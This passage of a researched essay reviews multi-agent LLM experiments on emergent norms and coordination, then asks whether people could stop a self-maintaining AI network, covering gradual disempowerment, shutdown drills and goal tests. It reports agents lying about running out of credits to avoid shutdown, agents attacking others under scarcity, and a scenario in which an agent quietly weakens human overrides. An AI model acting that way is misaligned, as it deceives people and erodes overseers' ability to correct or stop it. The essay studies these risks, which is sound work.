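In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) proposed a simpler explanation. They gave the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most identified a coordination game and correctly identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents might therefore have been reproducing results from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code narrowed an agent's options after a match, which made agreement more likely.

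In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models had treated the game as one with a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first match, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Recognising the game also doesn't explain why a group would abandon Q for M. The reply is convincing on both points. But the agents earned points for matching and were told to maximise their points, which explains why they aimed to agree.

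Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a stricter test for calling a shared habit a norm. The agents' reactions to one another must keep the habit in place, and similar groups must be able to settle on different habits. The naming game passes. However, Anagnou and Salge report a follow-up by Flint and colleagues (2026), which used eleven pairs of words and found that above a certain group size the same word wins every time. Depending on the model and the words, that size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. (The largest groups were simulations based on each model's measured choices.)

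A group shows goal-like persistence only if it returns to an outcome after a disturbance. A large group that always arrives at the same word from a fresh start doesn't meet that test, because in some cases it would also have stayed on the other word if it had started there.

### Information that only the group carries

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether a group's behaviour contains information that its members' separate behaviour lacks. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they needed to take different roles.

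One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well each member's guess does:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, Xₖ is the guess of member k, and t is the round. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Σ sums it over the members. For example, suppose two members each toss a coin, and the coins will match next round if and only if they match now. Whether they match now gives one bit of information about the next round, but neither coin gives any by itself, so S is 1 − 0 = 1. If the coins always landed the same way up and either one predicted the next round perfectly, S would be 1 − 2 = −1.

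Coins can get a positive score even though they have no aims, so a positive score is evidence of structure in a group, not of a goal. Riedl also warns against taking it as a sign of sophisticated thought.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also told the agents to think about what the others might do. As a control, Riedl shuffled the guesses to break the links between agents or between rounds. Only about 3.5% of the groups differed from the shuffled data at the 5% significance level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Pooling all 600 groups gave a very strong result. The evidence must therefore come from many groups that each differ slightly in the same direction, or from a few extreme ones, and we can infer little from it about any single group.

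A related measure, how well three agents together predict the group's next error, was clearly positive only when the prompt told agents to think about the others. So the most goal-directed coordination in the experiment came from an instruction in the prompt. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl calls the coordinated groups stable, but inferred this from how predictable they were, without disturbing them to test it. The groups also had no reason to keep themselves going, because each game ended when the group hit its target.

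Coordination can arise even when agents are unaware of each other. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a memory store that each took to be its own. Two of them held complementary halves of one calculation and could succeed only by finding each other's results in the store, which some did. Success depended on whether a model wrote down its intermediate result and looked at the store again. Models took this second look when the prompt included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" and not when it was left out, so deleting that sentence could end the coordination.

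Neither greater capability nor more reasoning reliably helped AI agents coordinate in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which tested them on nine problems that required coordination without prior agreement. Smaller models sometimes did worse when they reasoned for longer, because they assumed a shared convention that did not exist. The models included GPT-5.2, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the result may not hold for today's best models.

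### Norms on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with communities, comments and votes. Its homepage soon showed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Since agents far outnumbered posts, over a million agents had apparently never posted.

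In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents on a new platform for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on norms that differed between communities, and enforced those norms across community boundaries. Enforcement matters because it could restore a norm after an agent breaks it. But a month at the start of a new platform is too short to show that a norm lasts, and observation alone can't show whether the norm would fade if enforcement stopped.

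It is also unclear whether the agents were really socialising. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that their posts were either a thin imitation of human behaviour online, without sustained exchange, or a form of social life very unlike the human one. Imitation is a plausible explanation for the norms too. Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for a habit that people once enforced on one another and that a model reproduces because it learned from their writing. A model trained on many forum arguments can scold someone for posting off topic without having learned to do so from other agents.

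Moltbook's posts alone don't show how much of the activity people prompted. Many of its agents also work as people's assistants, and a person can tell an assistant what to post, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. Agents register with an access key, and presumably anyone with a key could also send a post by hand. Linking an account to a human operator is optional. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of what agents and their owners do together than of what agents do by themselves.

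### Societies left to run

Controlled experiments with agent societies avoid the problem of hidden owners. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents personas, memories and three ways to communicate, but no task. They ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. Each time, the agents contacted many others at first, then settled on a few lasting partners.

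Some of the same pairs formed in several worlds. Pairs that recurred in at least five of the ten worlds were 2.7 times as common as chance would predict, even after allowing for some agents being more sociable than others. The emotions and traits two agents expressed when they first met predicted whether they would pair up, but the similarity of their personalities did not. Alisch and colleagues established this recurrence with only one combination of model and personas, and agents in several other combinations did not form such selective pairs.

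Repeating a world shows that a pattern is reproducible, but it doesn't disturb the pattern once it exists. The closest thing to a disturbance was a pair falling silent. Only about 1.4% of silent pairs resumed contact in any given hour, so the society did not repair its broken ties. The pairs also had no effect on the society's survival, and Alisch and colleagues think the pairs probably formed because the agents had nothing else to do.

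In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days, with the same roles and rules. Agents died if they ran out of energy. They could vote to remove a member or create a new one, so a town could in principle replace agents that died.

| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Many votes and new rules, no recorded crimes |
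| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Continual theft, arson and violence |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Collapse within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Agents acted but did not coordinate |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Frequent votes, little agreement |

The base model was the only planned difference between the towns and explains most of what happened, though Akkil and colleagues report only one representative run of each town. The surrounding agents also mattered, since violations made up 4.6% of the agents' actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4% of the actions of the three Grok agents in the mixed town. A group can affect its members in this way without having an aim of its own.

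None of the towns gained a member. The survivors in the mixed town came closest. They approved a proposal for a new agent, drew up a welcome protocol and published a letter telling the newcomer that "Your Arrival Changes Everything". The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, but the agent never appeared. This is the experiment's best evidence of a group trying to preserve itself, but it is weak because the designers had provided the option of creating members, and a language model can write a moving letter from a dying town without aiming to preserve it. Anagnou and Salge advise researchers to measure what agents do rather than what they say, and by that standard the attempt failed.

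Individual agents seem more inclined to protect themselves. In the peaceful Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which agents begged for credits by falsely claiming they had none left and would shut down. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) in which agents were told only that they would die if their energy ran out. The agents reproduced without being told to, and under extreme scarcity the strongest models attacked others at rates that reached 80% or more. Anagnou and Salge attribute this to models learning to imitate how human writing treats death. Reproduction may keep a population going, as it does in yeast, without any member aiming to preserve the population.

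### Markets that improve or ruin themselves

*Economy of Minds* describes a market of AI agents with replacement built into its rules. The winner of each auction acts and pays its bid to the previous winner, so an agent earns money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to take over. All agents pay rent, and the software deletes those whose wealth falls below zero. It then adds variants of successful and failed agents until the population is full again. On a set of mathematics problems, the best run scored 57%, but the average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent that could tackle whole problems.

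In a test that came close to a disturbance, the researchers took a population of agents with one tool each, working on financial research tasks, and added a generalist with access to every tool. The generalist's lineage grew briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists multiplied. The division of labour survived because of the designers' reward and their rule for removing agents that performed poorly, and the population kept going because the software refilled it.

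Copying successful agents can also ruin a group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) let strategies spread by imitation in three games where everyone does better if all cooperate, but each agent gains by being selfish. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in all three games, while groups of four did substantially better in two of them. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a similar failure in simulated markets, where sellers can cause the whole market to collapse by setting prices that make sense for each of them individually. In both studies, the agents' behaviour formed a collective pattern that worked against the group's own survival.

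*Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that the behaviour of language-model agents depends on the market's rules for who can act, what they can see and how they trade. Changing those rules may therefore change an outcome that looks like the agents' own preference.

The clearest example of a group returning to its earlier behavior after a disturbance comes from simpler programs. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 experiment in which Calvano and colleagues let pricing algorithms learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with a temporary price war, although nobody had told them to collude. They settled on different prices in different runs, so the market's rules did not determine a single outcome.

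This collective pattern persisted somewhat as a goal would, because the algorithms' reactions resisted changes to it. But each algorithm was trying to earn profits, and high prices helped it do that, so we don't need to suppose that the group had a further aim. The same is true of the naming game, where agreement earned every agent points.

These experiments give good evidence that groups can develop preferences, roles and rules that nobody designed and that brief tests of one agent would miss. They give much weaker evidence about collective goals, partly because few of them looked for any. Emergence World can stage a sudden shortage or an infrastructure failure, for example, but the comparison of the five towns included neither. Researchers would also need to decide when several agents count as a single agent. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), philosophical accounts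 of group agency generally lack the formal tools to decide this.

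## Could people still stop or redirect such a network?

Experiments have given little evidence that groups of AI agents pursue aims of their own, but people could also have trouble stopping a network that had no aims. At present, people have at least six ways to control automated industry. They can cut off its electricity, stop selling it chips, freeze its money, vote as its owners, take it to court, or enter its buildings and switch off the machines.

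### What could weaken each lever

| Lever | What would weaken it | Would the network have to resist? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The network runs its own power stations, or shares a grid with homes and hospitals | No, firms may build their own plants just to get cheaper power |
| Chips | Automated plants make the replacements | No, chipmakers automate to raise output |
| Payment systems | Firms in the network mostly trade goods with one another and need little outside money | No, they may barter because it suits both sides |
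| Ownership | Owners stop checking, or companies have no human shareholders | No, owners and founders make those choices |
| Law | Nobody is clearly responsible, or the activity spans many countries | No, ordinary trade crosses borders too |
| Physical access | Sites have no staff, and few people know how to shut them down safely | Only to keep out people who are determined to get in |

People can stop or redirect the network by withholding electricity or chips only while it gets them from suppliers who might refuse. A self-maintaining network makes its own, so people would lose this control even if the network never resisted them. Withholding chips also works slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be running after six and a half years.

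Ownership, law and physical access let people give orders or use force. A network that can repair itself still stops when somebody cuts the power at the main switch, though it might not stay stopped. A repair robot whose job is to restore power could treat a deliberate shutdown as a fault and reverse it. The robot would only be doing its job, even though this would look like resistance. Engineers would have to design repair systems to recognise an authorised shutdown.

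An agent with a settled goal of its own would have a reason to resist, because people might take the goal away. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that such an agent could, without harming anyone, make people less likely to use their override, so that they kept their formal authority but it had no effect.

### Three ways for oversight to fail

People might have a working way to stop or redirect the network and still not use it. They might not see what the network is doing, no one may have authority over all of it, or stopping it might cut off things people depend on.

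Suppose ten thousand companies use purchasing agents built on the same model, and the model tends to buy slightly more computing power than its users need. Each company sees a small rise in its bills that looks like ordinary growth. Only somebody with all the companies' records could see the pattern, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that there may be no such person, because many users and organisations control the agents. They also expect agents to make decisions too fast for people to supervise as they happen. Speed matters less when a pattern builds up over years, since a statistics office could find it afterwards if companies had to report the right figures.

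Cultural change may be harder to see. *Memetic Capture* (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems gradually changed what people find meaningful or worth resisting. People would judge the change by their new preferences and might never feel they had lost anything, so elections and boycotts would not be enough to correct it. This is a real problem, but not everyone's preferences change at once. For example, parents who grew up without smartphones can compare their children's lives with their own, and many complain about the difference.

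Even when people see a problem, there may be nobody who can deal with all of it. A company has a board and a country has a government, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control system that anyone designed. People can therefore lose control through many separate decisions to delegate to AI, each sensible for whoever makes it. The lack of a central authority has also had advantages, because humanity's many parts have tended to fail in different ways and at different times. If most of those parts came to rely on the same few AI models, they could fail together, and there would still be no central authority to respond.

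People who can see everything a network does and have full authority over it may still be unable to stop it if they depend on it. Suppose a network schedules a city's food deliveries and runs the grid that supplies its hospitals. The government could order a shutdown, but it would have to reverse the order when the hospitals' generators ran out of fuel or the shops ran out of food. By contrast, closing the stock exchanges was a realistic option during the flash crash of 2010 because almost everyone can do without share trading for a day.

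This loss of control need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. People in that position might still be numerous and prosperous. By this standard, if a city can't switch off its network this year but could build a separate grid within five years, its people are in serious trouble, though not permanently disempowered.

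### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how a permanent loss could come about without a sudden takeover. They call the process gradual disempowerment, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they can't run without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs workers.
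3. As AI systems replace human labour and thought, institutions need people less, and votes and purchases may lose influence too.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture shapes what people buy and vote for.
5. The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

This can happen without any AI system aiming for it. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, and every £1 it spends on schools eventually brings in £1.20 because educated workers earn more. Machines then take over most jobs. Now £1 spent on schools brings in 20p, while £1 spent on power lines for data centres brings in £1.50. (The figures are invented.) Officials who have to balance the budget move money from schools to power lines, and an AI adviser that honestly forecasts revenue recommends the same.

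Voters can object, and if they win, the schools survive. But the treasury used to have its own reason to pay for schools, whereas now voters have to win the argument every year. Nothing in the example aims to ruin education, since the money would return to schools if educating people became profitable again.

The example doesn't require a self-maintaining network either, because people might still repair the power lines. Those crews would keep some influence because they could strike, but that influence would disappear too if robots replaced them. In Critch's production web, competition between companies leads to a similar outcome, but a state with no rivals could still lose its financial reason to educate people.

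### Would the owners let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes, questions whether everyone would lose power. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the machines and receive the income from them, which they could have AI systems invest. If AI systems earned wages, owners could keep making copies of them until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of computing. That would leave the AI systems little to save, and governments could tax whatever was left.

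A commenter objected that the critic's reasoning would also imply that companies can never grow, because competition should push their revenue down to their costs. Yet some companies do earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. The critic accepted that AI wages wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but expected them to come close.

The critic also finds it hard to see how leaders could lose control if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Honest AI advisers could warn these leaders of what was coming, and the group is small enough to reach an agreement. Each leader also has a reason to keep the agreement because they deal with one another repeatedly.

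The two rival firms that were tempted to drop their board meetings show how this works. Each earned 10 if both kept the meetings and 8 if both dropped them, while a firm that dropped them alone earned 12. Now suppose they face the same choice every year, and that if one firm drops its meetings, the other drops its own from the next year on. Dropping them first then gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. If d is the value a firm puts today on earning 1 next year, keeping the meetings is at least as good when

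10/(1 − d) ≥ 12 + 8d/(1 − d)

which holds if d is at least 0.5. Most firms value next year's profit at far more than half of this year's, so both would keep the meetings. This works only if each firm can tell whether the other still holds them, and it gets harder as the number of firms grows.

One critic of the idea of gradual disempowerment concludes that its convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave power in the hands of a few people. The critic guesses that a world in which AI systems are aligned and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The critic adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good for people, and that a problem that develops slowly leaves time to respond.

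### The authors' answers

Kulveit replied below the notes that the critic was wrong to think that a few dozen people control states and large companies. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, and officials to end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead served one person, such as a president, they would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight that. The critic asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals.

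Kulveit also pointed out that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects customs duties in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over them. Another commenter objected that kings did not give up their power without a fight. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. The objection seems right, since the example shows only that a title can outlast the power behind it.

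Kulveit's answer on property is stronger. In a later essay, *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, he notes that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that enforcing it depends on the state's power and willingness to act. The critic had asked why this would matter more than it does today. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner may starve without their pension. If everyone lived on income from capital, they would all be in the pensioner's position.

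Owners might also keep their money but stop thinking independently. The essay compares people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with parents, who can change what the child wants, often just by explaining consequences or suggesting something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection. The critic thinks people who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly and others would copy those who did well. Another commenter said that groups on humanity's side might need only 1% of the money spent on AI-made content to produce material about as engaging as everyone else's.

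One of Kulveit's co-authors doubted that leaders could cooperate, because they might fail to agree on how to divide the gains, or might accept deals that keep them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI systems take over. The more leaders accepted such deals, the harder it would be for the rest to refuse and still keep up.

The pensioner's problem is a good reason for most people to worry, but it doesn't apply to whoever runs the state. For those people, the argument relies on short-sightedness, failed bargaining or cultural change, which are all possible but less well supported. It therefore seems more likely that a small group would have control than that nobody would, at least if AI systems do what their owners want. The network would then remain under human oversight, though most people would have no part in that oversight.

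The critic also tried to make the best case for the other side. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and their systems don't seek power but divert more than 99% of what they produce to purposes of their own. Businesses that use these systems still outcompete those that don't. People adopt beliefs that excuse the arrangement and prefer AI products that don't tell them unwelcome truths. The critic found this more convincing than expected, though still unlikely. The systems in this scenario have purposes that nobody gave them, so it no longer describes a network without goals.

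### Would everyone else let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues, among others, every feedback loop makes matters worse and the public hardly reacts. Disruptive machines have often provoked organised opposition. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023.

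Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI, and the United States gives companies more freedom. Countries therefore seem more likely to follow different paths, some with violent conflict, than to slide into disempowerment together. People might even act against advanced AI before it arrives because they expect it. If their response is strong enough to change how AI develops, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", predicting disempowerment could prevent it.

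Jedlička is right that these scenarios need to explain why people don't fight back. But the historical cases are less encouraging than they look. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. Resistance should therefore work best early, while employers still need the workers who might strike.

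According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. If so, the outcome depends heavily on who commands those forces, which again suggests a small group in control.

Differences between countries could help or hinder oversight. A country that kept people in charge of its power stations would preserve skills that others might later need, but it would have no authority over networks elsewhere. Jedlička doesn't rule out human disempowerment, and warns that escaping earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee that humanity will escape this one.

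### Remedies

Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy. Agents could use their own currencies, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. People could also monitor what passes between the two. Separation would help less with physical shortages, because agents on both sides would still need the same electricity and chips.

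Tomašev and colleagues also propose verifiable credentials, which would let others check who or what they are dealing with. If a credential tied each agent to a person or company, a court would know whom to hold liable when one agent caused an accident. But if a million agents each contributed a millionth of a power shortage, making one owner pay would be pointless, and a tax or a limit on total use would work better.

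Lawmakers could also require a person to approve certain decisions, but they could not require this for every decision. If a network made a million decisions a day and a reviewer took five minutes over each, it would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and most would soon approve things without reading them. Approval makes more sense for large, slow decisions, such as whether to build a chip plant. A week's delay might ruin a trading firm, but it hardly matters to a project that takes years. These large decisions also determine whether a network could eventually supply itself.

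Regular practice may matter as much as the power to refuse. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions lose the ability to make judgements when they stop making them, and recommends reserving some important decisions for human deliberation even if AI could make them better. Sahoo's evidence is a simplified simulation, so the argument is more useful than the forecast of how many decades the decline would take. The same reasoning applies to dependence on the network. A city that practised running its grid and food deliveries by hand would find out how long it could manage without the network, and could fix the worst gaps before an emergency.

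*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments tax AI and give everyone a sum to invest, so that people depend less on yearly decisions by the state. The law would let people spend only the returns. This would spread ownership widely and so reduce the concentration of power that the critic expects. It would not remove the pensioner's problem, because people would still need the state to protect their investments.

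Governments could also slow AI development itself. They might require outside testing before a risky training run, or make companies wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Rules like these would give people more time to find and correct aims a model picked up in training. They matter less for gradual disempowerment, because they concern how capable models become and not how much of the economy people hand over to AI. A company could put an existing model in charge of another power station without breaking either rule. A 90-day wait is also short compared with the years it would take to build a separate grid or train people to run a chip plant again.

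## What observations would show that it was happening?

People would need to notice early if a network was ceasing to depend on them, because the remedies are slow. They would need separate tests for self-maintenance, goals and loss of oversight.

Suppose, for example, that a delivery company has 1,000 electric vans, 40 robots that repair them, and four depots, each with an AI agent that buys parts. Of its 30 employees, 20 respond remotely to queries from the vans, eight service the repair robots, and two manage the business. Each purchasing agent has instructions to keep 40 spare batteries, but each depot holds about 100, and nobody at the company knows why.

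Testers must first decide what belongs to the network, what to measure and for how long. Otherwise they could search the results for anything that happened to recover and call it the goal. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats these decisions as part of the experiment's design and says that calling something an agent does not settle them. In the example, the network is the vans, robots and purchasing agents, the outcome is the number of spare batteries, and each trial lasts two months.

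### Who still has to be there?

The most direct sign of self-maintenance would be a fall in the number of people needed in each sector AI depends on, from mining to chipmaking. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. For now, the only estimate is her guess that tens of millions of people are needed. The count should include people who build the infrastructure as well as those who run it, since CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists skilled tradespeople among the critical needs of America's AI build-out.

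Figures are easier to find for a single fleet. Waymo's robotaxis request advice from remote helpers in situations the software can't confidently handle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks. The ratio may have changed since, because the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 by October, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). The ratio also leaves out other work, such as the depot cleaning that Reist's *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026) describes.

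Senator Markey's office asked self-driving companies for a more useful measure: how many remote sessions they hold per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions change how the vehicle drives. A remote helper who only confirms what the car was about to do is easier to remove than one who corrects it.

The workers' skill also matters. The delivery company can train a new remote helper in a week but needs two years to train a new robot technician, so losing its eight technicians would do more lasting damage than losing its 20 helpers.

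A second measure is the share of worn-out equipment that the network replaces with equipment it made itself. Suppose the fleet wears out 10,000 parts a year, and its robots install 9,500 of the replacements but make only 300, mostly plastic brackets. The share is then 3% overall and zero for batteries and chips, which the vans need to run. The share is also zero for the AI industry as a whole, if Planned Obsolescence is right that removing all the people would still stop every major sector.

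The best test is to withdraw one kind of human help and time how long the network keeps working. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the AI industry and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. A withdrawal test could settle that question, which counting those people would not.

San Francisco had something close to such a test on 20 December 2025, when a blackout cut power to nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a helper to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, Waymo said in a passage that Stanford CIS quotes, but so many asked for help at once that requests backed up. Stalled cars blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

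This can happen even to a fleet that rarely needs help, because many cars may ask for it at once. If 1,000 cars each ask a one-minute question at the same moment and 70 helpers are on duty, the last car waits about 14 minutes. (The example is invented, though Waymo did have about 1,000 cars in the city.) Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, which makes it an imperfect test. Still, the blackout suggests that the average number of helpers per car is a poor guide to how long a fleet could do without them.

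The delivery company runs a cleaner test by sending its helpers home. Each day, 5% of the working vans get stuck in a way that only a helper could fix, so half the fleet is stuck after about two weeks. Separate trials show that the fleet could last three months without new parts and about a year without its technicians. With no people at all, it would last no longer than it does without helpers.

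### Does it reach the same outcome another way?

To test whether keeping surplus batteries is a goal, the company first removes 60 batteries from a depot, and the purchasing agent buys replacements. A simple reordering rule would do the same, so this shows little. The company then blocks the usual supplier, and the agent finds another. When the company blocks all purchases, the agent borrows batteries from other depots and has the robots recondition old ones. The stock returns to about 100 in nine out of ten trials, which is good evidence of goal-like persistence.

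The next test, borrowed from *Discovering Agents* (2022), changes what the agent's actions achieve. The company gives one depot new vans whose batteries can't be swapped, and tells the agent that spare batteries are now useless. The agent keeps ordering them, so it isn't buying them to keep deliveries on time.

The agent might still be ordering out of habit, regardless of the effect on the stock. To test this, the company has the supplier send that depot's orders somewhere else, so that ordering from that supplier no longer adds to the stock. Within a week the agent switches suppliers. Because it responds to whether the stock grows, even though the stock has no further use, the surplus seems to be a goal rather than a means to one.

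To find out whose goal it is, one can compare a model that assigns a goal to the whole fleet with a model of its parts. *Agents and Devices* (2018) made a similar comparison for a triangle moving around a small grid. It tests whether the triangle's path is better described as that of a "device", which reacts to what is in front of it according to a fixed table, or an "agent", which heads for a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score for how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does.

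*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* extends the idea to groups. Its example is a common kind of learning program in which an "actor" chooses whatever a "critic" predicts will earn the most reward, and the critic adjusts its predictions to make them more accurate. Neither part alone is maximising the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that is. The paper also excludes empty goals, such as indifference between all outcomes. That goal fits any behaviour, so attributing it to a system doesn't help predict what the system will do.

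For the fleet, let Pᵂ(x) be the probability that the model of the whole gave to a decision x before anyone made it, and Pᴾ(x) the probability that the model of the parts gave. Over a series of decisions, the evidence for the whole is

B = Σ log₂ [Pᵂ(x) / Pᴾ(x)]

In the first model, the fleet acts to keep 400 spare batteries, and in the second, each purchasing agent follows its written orders. On 100 new decisions, the first model gives each actual choice a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.5, so B is about 26. Each point of B doubles the odds in favour of a fleet-level goal, so this is overwhelming support for one, provided the models correctly account for how the decisions depend on each other instead of treating them as independent.

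But the second model was too crude. Each purchasing agent still builds up about 100 batteries when the company tests it alone. A model of the parts that includes this habit gives the actual choices a probability of 0.65. B is now about −12, which favors the model of the parts, so the fleet's apparent goal is the sum of four agents' separate goals.

Predicting a system's behaviour isn't enough to explain it, and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that outward behaviour can mislead about the mechanism behind it. So the company replaces the language model that all four agents run on. Each depot's stock drops to 40 and stays there, which confirms that the goal came from the old model.

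No one seems to have calculated a score of this kind for a real supply network. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the triangle's developers tried their method only in small grids. The work on groups applied its method to voting rules. A supply network has far more parts, and its owners would have to agree to let somebody disturb it.

### Can people stop it and trace its spending?

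Failed and reversed shutdowns are the clearest evidence of lost oversight, but a list of failures means little without the number of attempts. Recent attempts by Waymo and its regulator to stop or restrict the company's cars worked. During a blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reported. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

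A few successful shutdown drills don't prove much. If one shutdown in 20 would fail, the chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. It therefore takes about 60 drills without a failure to be reasonably sure that the failure rate is below 5%. The drills should be unannounced, and somebody should check later that the machines stayed off.

The delivery company runs 60 drills in which it orders its vans to stop. In 57 of them, the vans stop and stay stopped. In one, the order never arrives, and in two, the repair robots treat the stop as a fault and restart the vans.

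Spending by AI systems that no owner can explain could be another sign. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the scale of "unsupervised AI spending", but they give no figures. Unsupervised spending is a broader category than unexplained spending, because it includes purchases that a manager never approved but can still explain. An auditor could measure unexplained spending by asking owners to account for each payment in a random sample.

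It may be hard to know whom to ask about an agent's digital payments. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a public register of 386,665 agent identities in *The Web4 Agent Economy*. The owner of an identity can be different from the wallet that pays on its behalf. It is easier to know whom to ask at the delivery company, because every payment comes from one budget. Managers there can't explain $30,000 of the $500,000 spent in a month, and nearly all of the $30,000 went on surplus batteries. This audit alone might have exposed the problem.

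A rising share of trade in which both sides are machines would be a weaker sign, since the convenience of software alone can raise it. Nobody has a firm figure for this share. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments through x402, the main system for agents' purchases, over 30 days in the summer of 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each. Compared with the averages Ling and colleagues had found for the previous months, the daily number of payments was about a fifth lower, and their daily value was more than four-fifths lower. The two studies count payments slightly differently, but the difference between these declines is large enough to make the number of payments look like a bad measure of trade.

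The direction of the payments is more informative. If machines supplied one another, sellers would spend their income on other sellers. Ling and colleagues found almost no such spending. Most payments ran from a group of wallets to one central wallet, and money rarely flowed back as payment for something else. This pattern looks nothing like machines supplying one another, but it doesn't prove the payments were fake, because an ordinary billing service would produce it too.

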